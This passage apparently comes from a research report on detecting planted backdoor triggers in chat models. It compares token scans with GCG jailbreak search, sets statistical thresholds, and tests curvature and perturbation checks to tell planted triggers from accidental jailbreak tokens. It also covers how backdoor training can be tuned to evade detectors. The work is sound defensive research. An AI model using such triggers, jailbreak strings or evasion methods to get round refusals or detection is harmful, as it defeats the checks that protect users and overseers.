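With Llama 3's vocabulary, that chance is 18.7% for a single-token trigger. If the trigger then ranked first in half of cases, as it did across the 28 cells, a scan with a truly random pool would rank it first about 9% of the time. Having to guess which end of the prompt the trigger belongs at would halve that rate.

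Ranking first among 24,000 candidates also doesn't guarantee ranking first in the whole vocabulary. The calculation for a scan without hits applies here too. If none of the 24,000 random tokens beats the trigger, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 15 of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens would, which is still few enough to retest by hand.

Any search of this kind can fail if the trigger is missing from the candidate pool. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which compares methods for recovering triggers from text classifiers, excludes one method from the tests with the trigger "mb" because that method chooses from its own fixed list of tokens, which doesn't include "mb".

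The LessWrong post by Hughes and colleagues describes an earlier version of the scan, which used the smaller pool of 12,000 random tokens plus a hand-made dictionary. The post refers to a few hundred backdoored models, compared with roughly 800 in the later paper. Some results also differ. For example, the planted trigger on Qwen3-4B was near the middle of the ranking in the post but ranked 345th out of 24,000 in the later paper, within the top 2%. The figures in the two publications therefore shouldn't be combined as if they came from one experiment.

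### Why gradient search found other strings

The researchers compared the scan with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that builds an input instead of choosing one from a list. As Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, the tester chooses an output and appends a string of arbitrary tokens to the prompt. The model's gradients then give a quick estimate of which replacement tokens at each position would make the chosen output more likely. GCG keeps the most promising replacements, tries a random selection of them on the model and adopts the one that works best. It repeats these steps until the string stops improving.

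In symbols, GCG looks for a string s that minimises the loss

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

where x is the prompt, y is the chosen output and p is the probability that the model assigns to y after reading x and s. In ToxScreen, y was "Sure, here is", the typical opening of an answer that complies, and s had five tokens. The search kept 256 possible replacements for each position and tried 256 changes per step, for up to 300 steps. One run therefore tested at most 76,800 strings. Each test was also cheaper than in a token scan, because GCG only needs the probability of a fixed opening and doesn't have to generate an answer.

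The researchers also tried a version of GCG that searches for strings that weaken the model's internal signal for refusing, so it doesn't need a chosen output. The forum post reports that it produced stronger jailbreaks than ordinary GCG. However, both methods had a 0% recovery rate for planted triggers, compared with 42% for a scan that also measures how each token affects the weights involved in refusals. The ToxScreen paper also reports that gradient search never succeeded, but it mentions three methods, describes only two and contains no table of their results.

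Much of the failure comes from the loss function, which is low for any string that makes the model begin with "Sure, here is", whether or not an attacker planted it. If many five-token strings have this effect, GCG is likely to find one of them before it finds "pls". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) emphasises a further difficulty, which is that the input is discrete. Gradients describe the effect of small, smooth changes, but replacing one token with another is a jump, so the estimate can be wrong. The paper's method avoids gradients and builds up a trigger from promising single tokens.

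The published results exaggerate the token scan's advantage over GCG, because GCG had to find "pls" in the whole vocabulary, while the scan was given it in the pool. With a truly random pool, the scan's success rate would be closer to the 9% calculated above than to 50%. This would still be better than 0%, and scanning the whole vocabulary would remove the risk that a random draw misses the trigger.

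Earlier competitions also showed that a string can produce the target output without matching the planted trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, contestants received a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. They knew the outputs and had to reconstruct the triggers. The organisers scored how closely the proposed strings resembled the planted ones and, separately, how well they produced the outputs. According to Maloyan and colleagues, a high score for resemblance was much harder to achieve. The best methods hardly did better on resemblance than random sentences, which scored 0.14. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes that score to chance overlaps in wording, so it doesn't mean that random guessing recovered 14% of the triggers.

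*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which some searches got close to the planted triggers. The organisers planted a different trigger of 5 to 15 tokens in each of five Llama 2 models, and contestants looked for strings that would make the models answer harmful requests. The winning team first tried making random changes to a random string, but this was too inefficient with 32,001 tokens to choose from. They then compared the five models and kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed most, which left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Another contestant used a similar comparison and recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. When the winning team used gradients instead, they found strings that shared no tokens with the planted triggers, one of which worked better than the original.

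The successful searches relied on several models fine-tuned from the same base, which the tester in ToxScreen doesn't have. These searches succeeded because their candidate pool was smaller, and the gradients mainly helped find new jailbreaks.

Gradient methods sometimes work. In *CSO-LLM*, an older relative of GCG called Universal Adversarial Triggers recovered the one-token trigger "mb" from some of the text classifiers but not others. A search over discrete tokens did best by far, especially on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Classifiers are also an easier case than chat models, because they choose among a few labels and there is no need to guess how a harmful answer would begin.

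### What a scan costs

Each scan generates 3.6 million answers, so testing all 28 cells would require about 100 million. The time depends heavily on the length of the answers. If they average 100 tokens and the hardware produces 2,000 tokens per second, generating the answers for one scan takes 50 hours, plus the time for judging. If the answers are one-word labels, generating them takes a small fraction of that time.

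Methods that don't generate answers, such as *TokenScanner*, are much faster. Khilar ranks 49,152 tokens from the weights alone, without running the suspect model. In Khilar's tests on two small models, a token from the trigger ranked first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But the method has to compare the suspect model with the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. An attacker can defeat the method by training the backdoor to keep Khilar's measure low, which reduced recovery to zero while the trigger still worked every time. A token scan isn't vulnerable to this attack, because a trigger that works when a user types it also works when a tester inserts it in the same way.

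The tester can reduce the cost of a token scan by dividing it into stages. Most tokens have little effect on a well-behaved model, so it is wasteful to try each of them on 150 prompts. Suppose the tester tries all 128,256 tokens of the Llama 3 vocabulary on five prompts each, keeps those that produce the target behaviour at least four times, and tests only these on the full 150. The first stage takes about 641,000 answers. If a token has a true ASR of p and the five results are independent, it survives with probability

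5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A trigger with an ASR of 97% survives 99% of the time. The number of ordinary tokens that survive depends on the null floor. The table compares floors of 11%, the ASR of the backdoored Llama-3.2-1B refusal model without its trigger, and 53%, the median from the Llama-3.1-8B refusal scan. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that all ordinary tokens on a model are equally effective and that both models have the same vocabulary size.

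| ASR of ordinary tokens | Ordinary tokens that survive | Answers needed in both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | about 86 | about 650,000 |
| 53% | about 29,000 | about 5 million |

With the lower floor, the staged scan covers the whole vocabulary and generates less than a fifth as many answers as testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts. This removes the problem of the random draw, at least for single-token triggers. The tester could repeat the scan with the candidates at the other end of the prompt and generate only 1.3 million answers in total.

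With the higher floor, the first stage removes too few tokens, so an intermediate stage helps. If the tester tries the 29,000 remaining tokens on 20 new prompts and keeps those with at least 18 hits, only about 15 ordinary tokens remain, and the whole scan takes about 1.2 million answers. The trigger passes both stages 97% of the time. In practice more ordinary tokens would remain, because some are much more effective than the median. A token with a true ASR of 80% would pass both stages about 15% of the time.

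The choice of the first five prompts matters more than one would expect from the formula. If the model answers two of them almost whatever the tester adds, a token needs hits on only two of the other three to survive. The tester can avoid this by first running a few hundred random tokens on all the prompts and choosing five that the model nearly always refuses. A strong trigger should still work on these, but a weaker one may work only on requests the model was already close to answering.

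The main drawback of this shortcut is that it often misses weak triggers. A trigger with an ASR of 64%, like the strongest refusal backdoor on OLMo-3-7B in the main results, gets four or more hits out of five only 41% of the time. At an ASR of 22%, the figure for Qwen3-4B, the chance falls to about 1%. Keeping tokens with three or more hits raises the chance for the OLMo-3-7B trigger to 75%. With a floor of 11%, however, about 1,500 ordinary tokens would then pass, and testing them on 150 prompts each would take about 220,000 more answers.

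## How high a token must score before it counts

Even if the model has no backdoor, the highest score among 24,000 tokens will look impressive. Suppose every random token has a true attack success rate (ASR) of 11%, so that 150 prompts give 16 or 17 hits on average. By chance, the highest-scoring token will typically get about 34 hits, an ASR of 23%, which is about twice its true rate. If the true ASR is 53%, the highest-scoring token will reach about 69%.

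### The spread that chance produces

If a token has a true ASR of p and the tester tries it on n prompts, the standard deviation of the measured ASR is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard deviation of a measured attack success rate (ASR) is the typical distance between the measured and the true value. With 150 prompts, it is 2.6 percentage points for a true ASR of 11% and 4.1 points for 53%. If the tester had tried only one token, a score two standard deviations above the average would be fairly strong evidence of a trigger. But among 24,000 harmless tokens, about 550 will score that high by chance.

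The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% risk across the whole scan, each token is allowed a risk of 0.05/24,000, or about one in 480,000. On a bell curve, that is 4.6 standard deviations above the average. A token must then score about 23% to count if the floor is 11%, and about 72% if the floor is 53%.

The bell curve is only an approximation. The binomial distribution gives the exact number of hits a token needs.

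| True ASR of all random tokens | Typical top score by luck | Bar from the bell curve | Exact bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 23% | 23% | 37 of 150 hits (24.7%) |
| 53% | 69% | 72% | 108 of 150 hits (72.0%) |

The two methods agree for the higher floor but not for the lower one, where high scores are more common than the bell curve predicts. With a threshold of 23%, at least one harmless token would pass in about 27% of scans, instead of the intended 5%.

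Testing each token on more prompts brings the bar closer to the floor. With 600 prompts per token, the standard deviation halves and the higher bar falls from 72% to about 62%, but the scan takes four times as much compute.

### Real tokens differ by more than chance

These bars are right only if all random tokens are equally effective. But a stray bracket may disturb a model more than the word "table" does, so the scores spread more widely than the formula predicts. Suppose the true ASRs on a model with a 53% floor have a standard deviation of 8 points. Chance variation of 4.1 points would raise the standard deviation of the scores to about 9 points, and more than 400 harmless tokens would pass the 72% bar.

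Statisticians met the same problem when they began to test thousands of genes at once. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) distinguishes the theoretical null, the spread that a formula predicts for ordinary cases, from the empirical null, which the analyst estimates from the data. One example compares the exam pass rates of two groups of pupils at 3,748 Californian high schools. The theoretical null clearly didn't fit, although the test used the same binomial reasoning as the bars above.

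Even a modest difference in spread matters this far from the average. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) examines gene data in which the empirical spread was 1.33 times the theoretical one. If token scores behaved the same way, an average of six or seven of 24,000 harmless tokens would pass the corrected bar, instead of 0.05. The binomial bar is therefore a minimum, and the tester needs the scores of real random tokens to find the null floor.

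Running the prompts without any added token isn't a reliable way to set the null floor, because inserting a token can raise the ASR by itself. The strongest refusal backdoor that Hughes and colleagues trained into Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 23% without its trigger, but the median random token in their scan of that model and behaviour reached 53%. Different prompts or judging may explain part of the gap. The 11% for Llama-3.2-1B was also measured without an added token, so it may be too low as a null floor.

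The floor also applies only to the set of prompts used to measure it. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that looks for triggers in individual inputs while a model is in use. The detector's average score on clean inputs ranged from about 0.68 for summarisation to 0.83 for maths problems, so a threshold set on one kind of input could be badly wrong for another. A tester who changes the harmful requests in a token scan has to run the random tokens again to get a new floor.

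### Empirical p-values

A p-value is the probability that an ordinary token would score at least as high as the suspect. The tester can calculate one from the random tokens without assuming a bell curve:

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

Here m is the number of random tokens and b is the number of them that score at least as high as the suspect. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula adds one. Without the added one, a suspect that outscored every random token would get a p-value of zero, as if chance could never produce such a score. In the paper's example, 30,000 genes are each compared with 1,000 random rearrangements of the data. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any real effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

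With 24,000 random tokens, the smallest possible p-value is 1/24,001, or about 0.00004. This is 20 times the Bonferroni threshold for 24,000 tests, so no token can pass. Reaching the threshold would take about 480,000 random tokens, more than most vocabularies contain. The p-value also shouldn't be used for the top-scoring random token, because that token scores higher than all the others by definition and so gets the smallest possible p-value whether or not the model has a backdoor.

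Empirical p-values are more useful for strings the tester chose beforehand. With a list of 500 suspicious strings, the corrected significance level is 0.05/500, or 0.0001. A string passes if no more than one of the 24,000 random tokens scores at least as high.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that p-values of this kind are valid on average if the reference cases and the harmless test cases come from the same distribution. A six-token phrase therefore needs random six-token strings as its reference. Because the guarantee holds only on average, an unlucky reference set can still make the p-values of all 500 strings too small at once.

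### Allowing some false hits

The Bonferroni correction guards against even one false hit, which is stricter than necessary if the tester can easily retest a few dozen strings. The tester can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all reported hits. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/N, where q is the acceptable share of false hits, and reports the k strings with the smallest p-values. With 500 strings and q = 10%, the limit is 0.0002 for the first string and 0.002 for the tenth.

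The p-values aren't independent, because every string is compared with the same set of random tokens. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still limits the expected share of false hits. But a false hit here is a string no more effective than the random ones, so a string that jailbreaks the model counts as a correct discovery even if nobody planted it.

### How far the winner stands out

To judge the winner of the scan, the tester can measure its distance from the bulk of the random tokens. The ordinary standard deviation is a poor unit for this, because a few extreme tokens inflate it. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is more robust. The tester finds the median ASR, takes each token's distance from it, and then takes the median of those distances. The outlier score is

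(ASR − median ASR)/(1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the unit equal to one standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve.

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) used this kind of score to find backdoors in image classifiers. For each label, it looked for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the classifier assign that label to any image. A label with a backdoor needs an unusually small patch, so *Neural Cleanse* flagged every label whose patch size was more than two units below the median. All six backdoored models had a label more than three units from the median, and none of the matching clean models had a label more than two units from it.

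In a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, the researchers flagged the backdoored label and 23 others. That is roughly the number to expect from this cut-off, since a bell curve puts about 29 of 1,283 values that far below the median. The researchers did not consider this a problem, because their repair method could fix all the vulnerable labels. A scan of 24,000 tokens needs a cut-off closer to 4.6 than to 2.

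If the Llama-3.1-8B refusal scan, with its median of 53%, had a MAD of 6 points, one unit would be 8.9 points, and a trigger with an ASR of 97% would score 4.9, just above the cut-off. With a MAD of 7 points, even a trigger with an ASR of 100% would score only 4.5, below the cut-off. On some models, then, even a trigger that always works may be unable to pass.

The score also can't be computed when more than half of the random tokens have the same ASR, for example 0% on a model that refuses everything, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. The tester can instead count how many random tokens reach the suspect's score. Ties are common because scores move in steps of one prompt, and the safe rule is to count a tied token as having reached the suspect's score. *IDEA* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for AI agents that operate apps. The detector treats ties in the same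 way, raising an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold.

### When first place means nothing

Hughes and colleagues call the planted trigger's first place in the Qwen3-4B classifier scan "vacuous", because 97% of the random tokens changed the label too. If we assume for simplicity that every random token has a true ASR of 97%, about 1% of them, or 250 tokens, would change the label on all 150 prompts by chance. A perfect trigger could only tie with them for first place. The bell-curve threshold would be 103%, which no token can reach.

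Before a full scan, the tester can check whether the bar is too high by running a few hundred random tokens and calculating it. If the bar is close to or above 100%, the scan needs harder prompts or a stricter definition of success. A high success rate among random tokens is also worth reporting, because Hughes and colleagues regard a model that almost anything can jailbreak as anomalous, although that doesn't reveal the trigger or prove that there is one.

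### Retesting on fresh prompts

The top token's score is almost always higher than its true ASR, because the tester chose it for its high score, which is partly luck. In the first example, where every token has a true ASR of 11%, the top token gets 34 hits on the original prompts but will probably get only about 16 or 17 on the same number of new ones.

When tokens differ in their real effect, luck explains only part of the top token's lead over the median. Suppose the median ASR is 53%, and chance and real differences between tokens each contribute a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The combined standard deviation is 5.8 points, and the best of 24,000 tokens scores about 76%. Since the two sources contribute equally, about half of its 23-point lead is luck, and a retest should give an ASR of 64% or 65%.

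The retest needs new prompts of the same kind as the scan's. If the model is set to always choose its most probable next token, the old prompts will produce the same answers and the same lucky score. A ranking may change greatly with new data. In a study of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer, Efron found about 50 likely candidates, but expected that repeating the whole study would give a list of 50 that barely overlapped with the first.

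Retesting also makes it easier to find weak triggers. If the tester retests only the top 20 tokens, the Bonferroni correction covers 20 tests instead of 24,000. With a floor of 11%, the number of hits a token needs on the new prompts falls from 37 to 29. A trigger with a true ASR of 22% would meet the original threshold about a quarter of the time. If ordinary tokens differ only by chance, it would both reach the top 20 and pass the retest about 60% of the time.

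The tester should report the ASR from the retest alone, with a confidence interval. For its false-alarm rates, *IDEA* uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For a token with 135 hits on 150 new prompts, this method gives a 95% interval of about 84% to 94%.

### Errors by the judge

Fresh prompts don't help if the judge makes the same mistake on them. A judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real hits that it recognises, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of misses that it recognises. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the relation between the true rate p and the measured one:

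measured ASR = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a true ASR of 11% becomes 14%, and a true ASR of 97% becomes 87%. If these error rates are the same for every token, they compress the scores but leave the order intact. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to reverse the distortion. In the notation above,

p = (measured ASR + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

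The correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between tokens, as they do when the judge labels garbled answers as compliant. If a token makes the model produce only gibberish and the judge labels 40% of those answers as compliant, the measured ASR is 40% although the true ASR is zero. Correcting it with the judge's usual error rates gives 41%.

Much smaller differences can reverse a close comparison. In one example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a version of a system that is really 2 percentage points better than another appears 0.25 points worse because the judge is 3 points less sensitive to its answers. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using the same error rates to correct two models' scores can favor the wrong model with high apparent confidence.

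The tester therefore has to check the judge separately for each leading token. Checking 50 supposed hits for each of the top 20 tokens means reading 1,000 answers, which is feasible by hand. If only half of a token's supposed hits are real, its ASR is about half of what the judge reported. The tester should also include some supposed misses, and mix in answers from random tokens so that whoever reads the answers doesn't know which tokens are suspected triggers.

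A second automatic judge is cheaper but may share the first one's faults. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, hand-checked two public tests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and found that their labels didn't reliably track actionable harm. ToxScreen uses HarmBench's classifier as its refusal judge.

### What a clean control adds

Random tokens show whether a suspect is unusual on one model, while a clean control shows whether it would be unusual without the poisoning. This matters because the same tokens can rank high on many models with a common origin. Khilar, who ranks tokens by changes in the weights, compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model and found a correlation of 0.78 between their raw scores. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores on clean models:

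z = (score on the suspect − mean score on clean models)/standard deviation on clean models

Khilar sets a minimum standard deviation because very small ones would give some tokens huge z-scores by chance. Khilar also compares the suspect model's highest score with the highest scores from clean models, which accounts for the number of tokens tested.

A token scan could use the same approach, but testing all 24,000 tokens on five clean controls, with 150 prompts per token, would require 18 million more answers. Testing only the top 300 tokens on the controls would reduce that to 225,000.

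The tester rarely has a clean control. A tester who knows which public model the suspect came from can make a substitute by fine-tuning that model on harmless data. Khilar reports that the clean models needn't share the suspect's task, but differences in training can still cause false alarms. Khilar's method wrongly flagged two of six clean models until a further step put the sizes of the models' weight changes on a common scale.

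If the suspect model's origin is unknown, the tester can try the highest-scoring tokens on other chat models of similar size. A token that weakens refusals on all of them is a poor candidate for a planted trigger. A token that works only on the suspect model is a better candidate, but this is still weak evidence of poisoning because the models differ in many other ways.

### How well thresholds hold up in published evaluations

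Researchers often set thresholds using very few clean examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used four clean adapters (small add-ons to a model's weights) and 30 poisoned ones. Every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, but the researchers warn that testing more clean adapters might raise the threshold. They are right, because zero false alarms on four clean adapters is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence.

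Larger samples bring the false-alarm rate closer to its target. The detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) checks individual prompts for triggers. The researchers set its threshold on 50 clean prompts, aiming for 5% false alarms, and measured rates between 5.2% and 7.6% on clean models.

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still miss a backdoor whose attacker wants to avoid detection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first ran three detectors on 140 models from an established competition. The detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0% to 17% of the clean ones.

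The researchers then planted backdoors in a small text classifier, RoBERTa-base, and varied how intensely they trained it. Conservative training used 0.5% poisoned examples instead of 3%, with a lower learning rate, and stopped when the attack success rate reached 70%. Aggressive training used a higher learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data. Each approach made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons with moderate training. In the worst case, detection fell from 100% to 0%.

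Two of these detectors search for triggers with gradients, and aggressive training defeats them by removing the clues around the trigger. A token scan doesn't need those clues, but tokens similar to the trigger may not set off the backdoor. Conservative training is the greater threat to a scan because it can leave the trigger's ASR too close to the null floor. On a chat model with a floor of 53%, for example, an ASR of 70% means 105 hits out of 150, three short of the exact bar. Hughes and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples, partly in response to Yan and colleagues, but the lowest share Hughes and colleagues tested was 1%, twice the share in the conservative attack.

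## Telling a planted trigger from a token that jailbreaks the model anyway

Retesting a token on fresh prompts can confirm that it makes a model answer harmful requests, but not that somebody planted it. In the Llama-3.1-8B refusal scan by Hughes and colleagues, the median random token had an attack success rate (ASR) of 53%. A high ASR is therefore evidence that the tester can elicit the behaviour, but the token may only be a jailbreak token, which weakens the model's refusals even though no attacker chose it.

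### Where jailbreak tokens come from

One source of these accidental jailbreaks is the fine-tuning that installs the backdoor. In their LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues report that their backdoored models were also much easier to break with ordinary jailbreaks. The training data probably explains part of this. Every poisoned example for a refusal backdoor pairs the trigger with a harmful answer, and training on harmful answers may weaken refusals in general. Once the model is close to answering a request, an unrelated token can be enough to make it comply.

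Some meaningless inputs act like triggers even in models that nobody poisoned. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) used a simple random search to build such inputs for four ordinary chat models of about 7 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence of 100 tokens meant to make the model start a particular harmful answer, although the prompt contained no request. They call these sequences natural backdoors. Depending on the model, the search succeeded for 52% to 90% of the 50 harmful behaviours they tried.

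This result is weak evidence about single tokens. Each success took tens of thousands of trials on average, and replacing any one token hardly changed the effect, so the sequence worked as a whole. The success rates also count the best answer at any point in the search. But a tester who finds a long, meaningless string that jailbreaks a model can't treat it as a sign of tampering, because a clean model probably has such strings too.

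Researchers met the same problem earlier with image classifiers. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which sums up a US intelligence community research programme on hidden backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe "natural trojans". These are weaknesses that a model develops by learning a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that they could cause a scanner called ABS to wrongly flag more than 400 of 552 clean models when it had to allow for triggers as large as 3,200 pixels.

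Large natural triggers are easy to find in clean image models because a large patch gives the search many pixels to change. By the same reasoning, a scan of single tokens should find fewer natural triggers than a search for long strings. There is little direct evidence for this, since Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural trojans in language models.

### The curvature test

Hughes and colleagues looked inside the model for a difference between planted triggers and jailbreaks. They began with the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's activations that is strong when the model is about to refuse. A backdoor might damage this pattern and make it weaker than in a clean model, but the post reports that the difference was too small to use.

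Their curvature test instead measures how a token changes the connection between the refusal pattern and the model's weights. The test starts with a readout of how strongly the model is inclined to refuse:

B(θ, x) = ⟨h(θ, x), d⟩

Here θ is the weights, x is the input, h is the activations at one chosen layer and position, and d is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. For backdoors that change the tone of an answer, d is instead the direction for negative sentiment.

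A low B can't distinguish a planted trigger from a jailbreak, because both can reduce the refusal signal. The test therefore uses a mixed second derivative:

M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

M is a table with one row for each weight and one column for each number in the input's embeddings. Each entry is a second derivative that measures how a small change in one input number changes one weight's influence over B. Second derivatives describe how a surface curves, which is where the test gets its name.

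The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, reduces the table to one number. It is the greatest total change in the weights' influence that an input change of a fixed small size can produce. If σ₁ is large, the refusal signal depends on the input and the weights jointly. The suppression ratio compares σ₁ with and without a candidate token c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c)/σ₁(prompt without c)

A ratio of 1 means the token leaves the connection intact, and a ratio of 0.2 means the token removes four fifths of it.

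A toy model with one weight shows why this could separate the two kinds of token. Suppose B = g × w × x, where x is how harmful the request appears to the model, w is a refusal weight and g is a switch that is normally 1. If w is 2 and x is 3, B is normally 6. A jailbreak that makes the request look harmless might lower x to 0.5, which reduces B to 1. A backdoor might lower g to 0.1, which reduces B to 0.6. The model would probably comply in both cases. But with g held fixed, the mixed derivative of B with respect to w and x is g, which stays at 1 for the jailbreak and falls to 0.1 for the backdoor. In this example, ρ has the same two values.

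In a real model, M is too big to write down. For a model with 200 million weights and a prompt of 50 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, M would have about 41 trillion entries. Hughes and colleagues restrict the calculation to the last few layers and find σ₁ by power iteration. Power iteration starts with an arbitrary input change, calculates its effect on the weights' influence, converts the result back into a new input change and repeats. After enough rounds, only the input change with the strongest effect remains. Each half of a round takes about as much computation as two backward passes, the calculation that produces gradients during training.

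The theory behind the test is less settled than the formulas suggest. Hughes and colleagues write that a trigger gives M one dominant direction, and also that it bypasses the refusal mechanism and so lowers σ₁. Both can be true, but only the fall in σ₁ justifies looking for low ratios. The toy model also assumes the kind of switch the test is meant to detect.

### What the curvature test separated

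Hughes and colleagues plotted each candidate's ρ against its ASR. Most candidates with an ASR of at least 30% were jailbreak-like tokens, and most of these had a ρ above 0.80. The planted triggers had a lower ρ. Keeping only candidates with a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and retained nearly all of the planted triggers.

It is unclear how well this would work on a new model. The paper sets the threshold for ρ at 0.70 when describing the method but uses 0.80 in the results, and doesn't explain the change. If the researchers chose 0.80 after seeing the results, the separation would look better than it is. Each planted trigger's value in the plot is also an average over several types of attack on one model, which could hide individual failures.

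The candidates also came from a curated dictionary of harmless control strings, single tokens, common words and phrases related to particular concepts. The researchers didn't run the test on the 24,000 random tokens from the main scan. On the Llama-3.1-8B refusal model, at least half of those tokens, or about 12,000, would pass the 30% ASR threshold. If 1% of them also had a low ρ, the tester would have 120 spurious triggers to examine.

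A low ratio doesn't identify the attacker's exact wording either. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama had an ASR of up to 97%, with a ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. Nobody had planted those phrases, but they seem to set off the same backdoor, so finding one is still useful to a tester who wants to know whether the model is compromised.

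In their post, Hughes and colleagues report a 42% recovery rate from combining the curvature score with the refusal readout, against 0% for GCG. GCG was at a disadvantage because it had to construct a string, as it did in the comparison with the token scan. They also give no recovery rate for ranking by ASR alone on the same models, so readers can't tell how much of the 42% is due to curvature. Attackers can also train a backdoor to evade any detector they know about.

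### Testing altered versions of the string

A tester can also check a candidate without looking inside the model, by changing the string and seeing whether it still works. Attackers want a trigger to be reliable, while a string that an optimiser has tuned to one model may stop working when a few characters change. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) tried both small and large changes. For small changes, they switched the string to lower, upper or title case, or inserted a symbol such as an asterisk. For large changes, they added an instruction such as "Be concise" after the string.

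They first used this as the last stage of a detector for Llama 2 models from the TrojAI programme, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce a fixed response. In one set-up, they combined ten altered versions of each candidate with five short openings to make 50 prompts. The candidate's score was the fraction of these prompts that produced the same response, so 40 matching responses gave a score of 0.8. Each model received the highest score among its candidates.

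On 12 test models, six clean and six poisoned, every poisoned model scored higher than every clean one. A version with a broader search for candidates scored the poisoned model higher in 35 of the 36 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean model, an AUC of 0.97. The one misranked pair came from a harmless sequence that survived the changes.

Bhasin and colleagues then tested a case closer to the jailbreak problem. Using the five Llama 2 models from *Competition Report*, they tried to distinguish the planted triggers from the strings that contestants had submitted. They altered each string and measured how much the average harmfulness of the answers changed, as scored by a separate model.

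| Change in the harm score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters changed, planted trigger | 4% | 2% | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| Characters changed, contestants' strings | 44% | 6% | 29% | 56% | 42% |
| Instruction added, planted trigger | 7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 24% |
| Instruction added, contestants' strings | 136% | 28% | 78% | 141% | 54% |

The planted trigger was more stable than the average submission in every comparison. The AUC was 0.90 for added instructions and 0.84 for changed characters. However, no single cut-off would work well for all five models. With an added instruction, the planted trigger's harm score in model 4 changed by 73%, more than the average submission's did in models 2 and 5. A tester should therefore compare candidates on the same model.

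It is also unclear whether a real trigger should keep working when the tester adds an instruction. In the TrojAI tests, Bhasin and colleagues accepted a candidate as a trigger if the added text changed the answer a lot, although their overview of the method describes real triggers as still working when text is added. The type of backdoor may explain the difference. A TrojAI trigger leads straight into a memorised response, which extra text can interrupt, while the contest triggers only switched off refusals.

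Continuing to work after small changes isn't a reliable sign that a trigger was planted either. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that altered or partial versions of a planted trigger often worked, but much less often on Phi-4-mini than on Llama-3.1-8B, so a real trigger on a model like Phi-4-mini could fail this test. When many versions work, the tester may not be able to tell which one the attacker planted, though Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an approximate trigger is often enough to show that a model is compromised.

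A high null floor causes another problem. Most tokens jailbreak such a model, so a jailbreak token will probably still work after the tester changes its spelling. Suppose the floor is 53%, and the change lowers a jailbreak token's ASR from 70% to 53% and a planted trigger's from 97% to 72%. Both lose about a quarter of their ASR, but the jailbreak token loses its entire lead over the floor, while the trigger keeps 19 of its 44 points. The tester should therefore measure how much of the lead remains.

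### A checklist of controls

Once a scan has produced a short list, the tester can try to rule out innocent explanations for each candidate.

| Control | What the tester does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | Repeats the test on harmful requests from another source | The token only suits the topics or wording of the original prompts |
| Other positions | Moves the token to the start, middle and end of the prompt | Any interruption at that point has the same effect |
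| Similar tokens | Tests spelling variants, synonyms and unrelated tokens of the same type | All strings of that type have the effect |
| Base model | Tests the token on the model before fine-tuning and, if possible, on a clean fine-tune | The token was already a jailbreak, or its ordinary meaning produces the behaviour |
| Second target behaviour | Checks whether the token also changes something unrelated, such as tone | The token disrupts the model in general |

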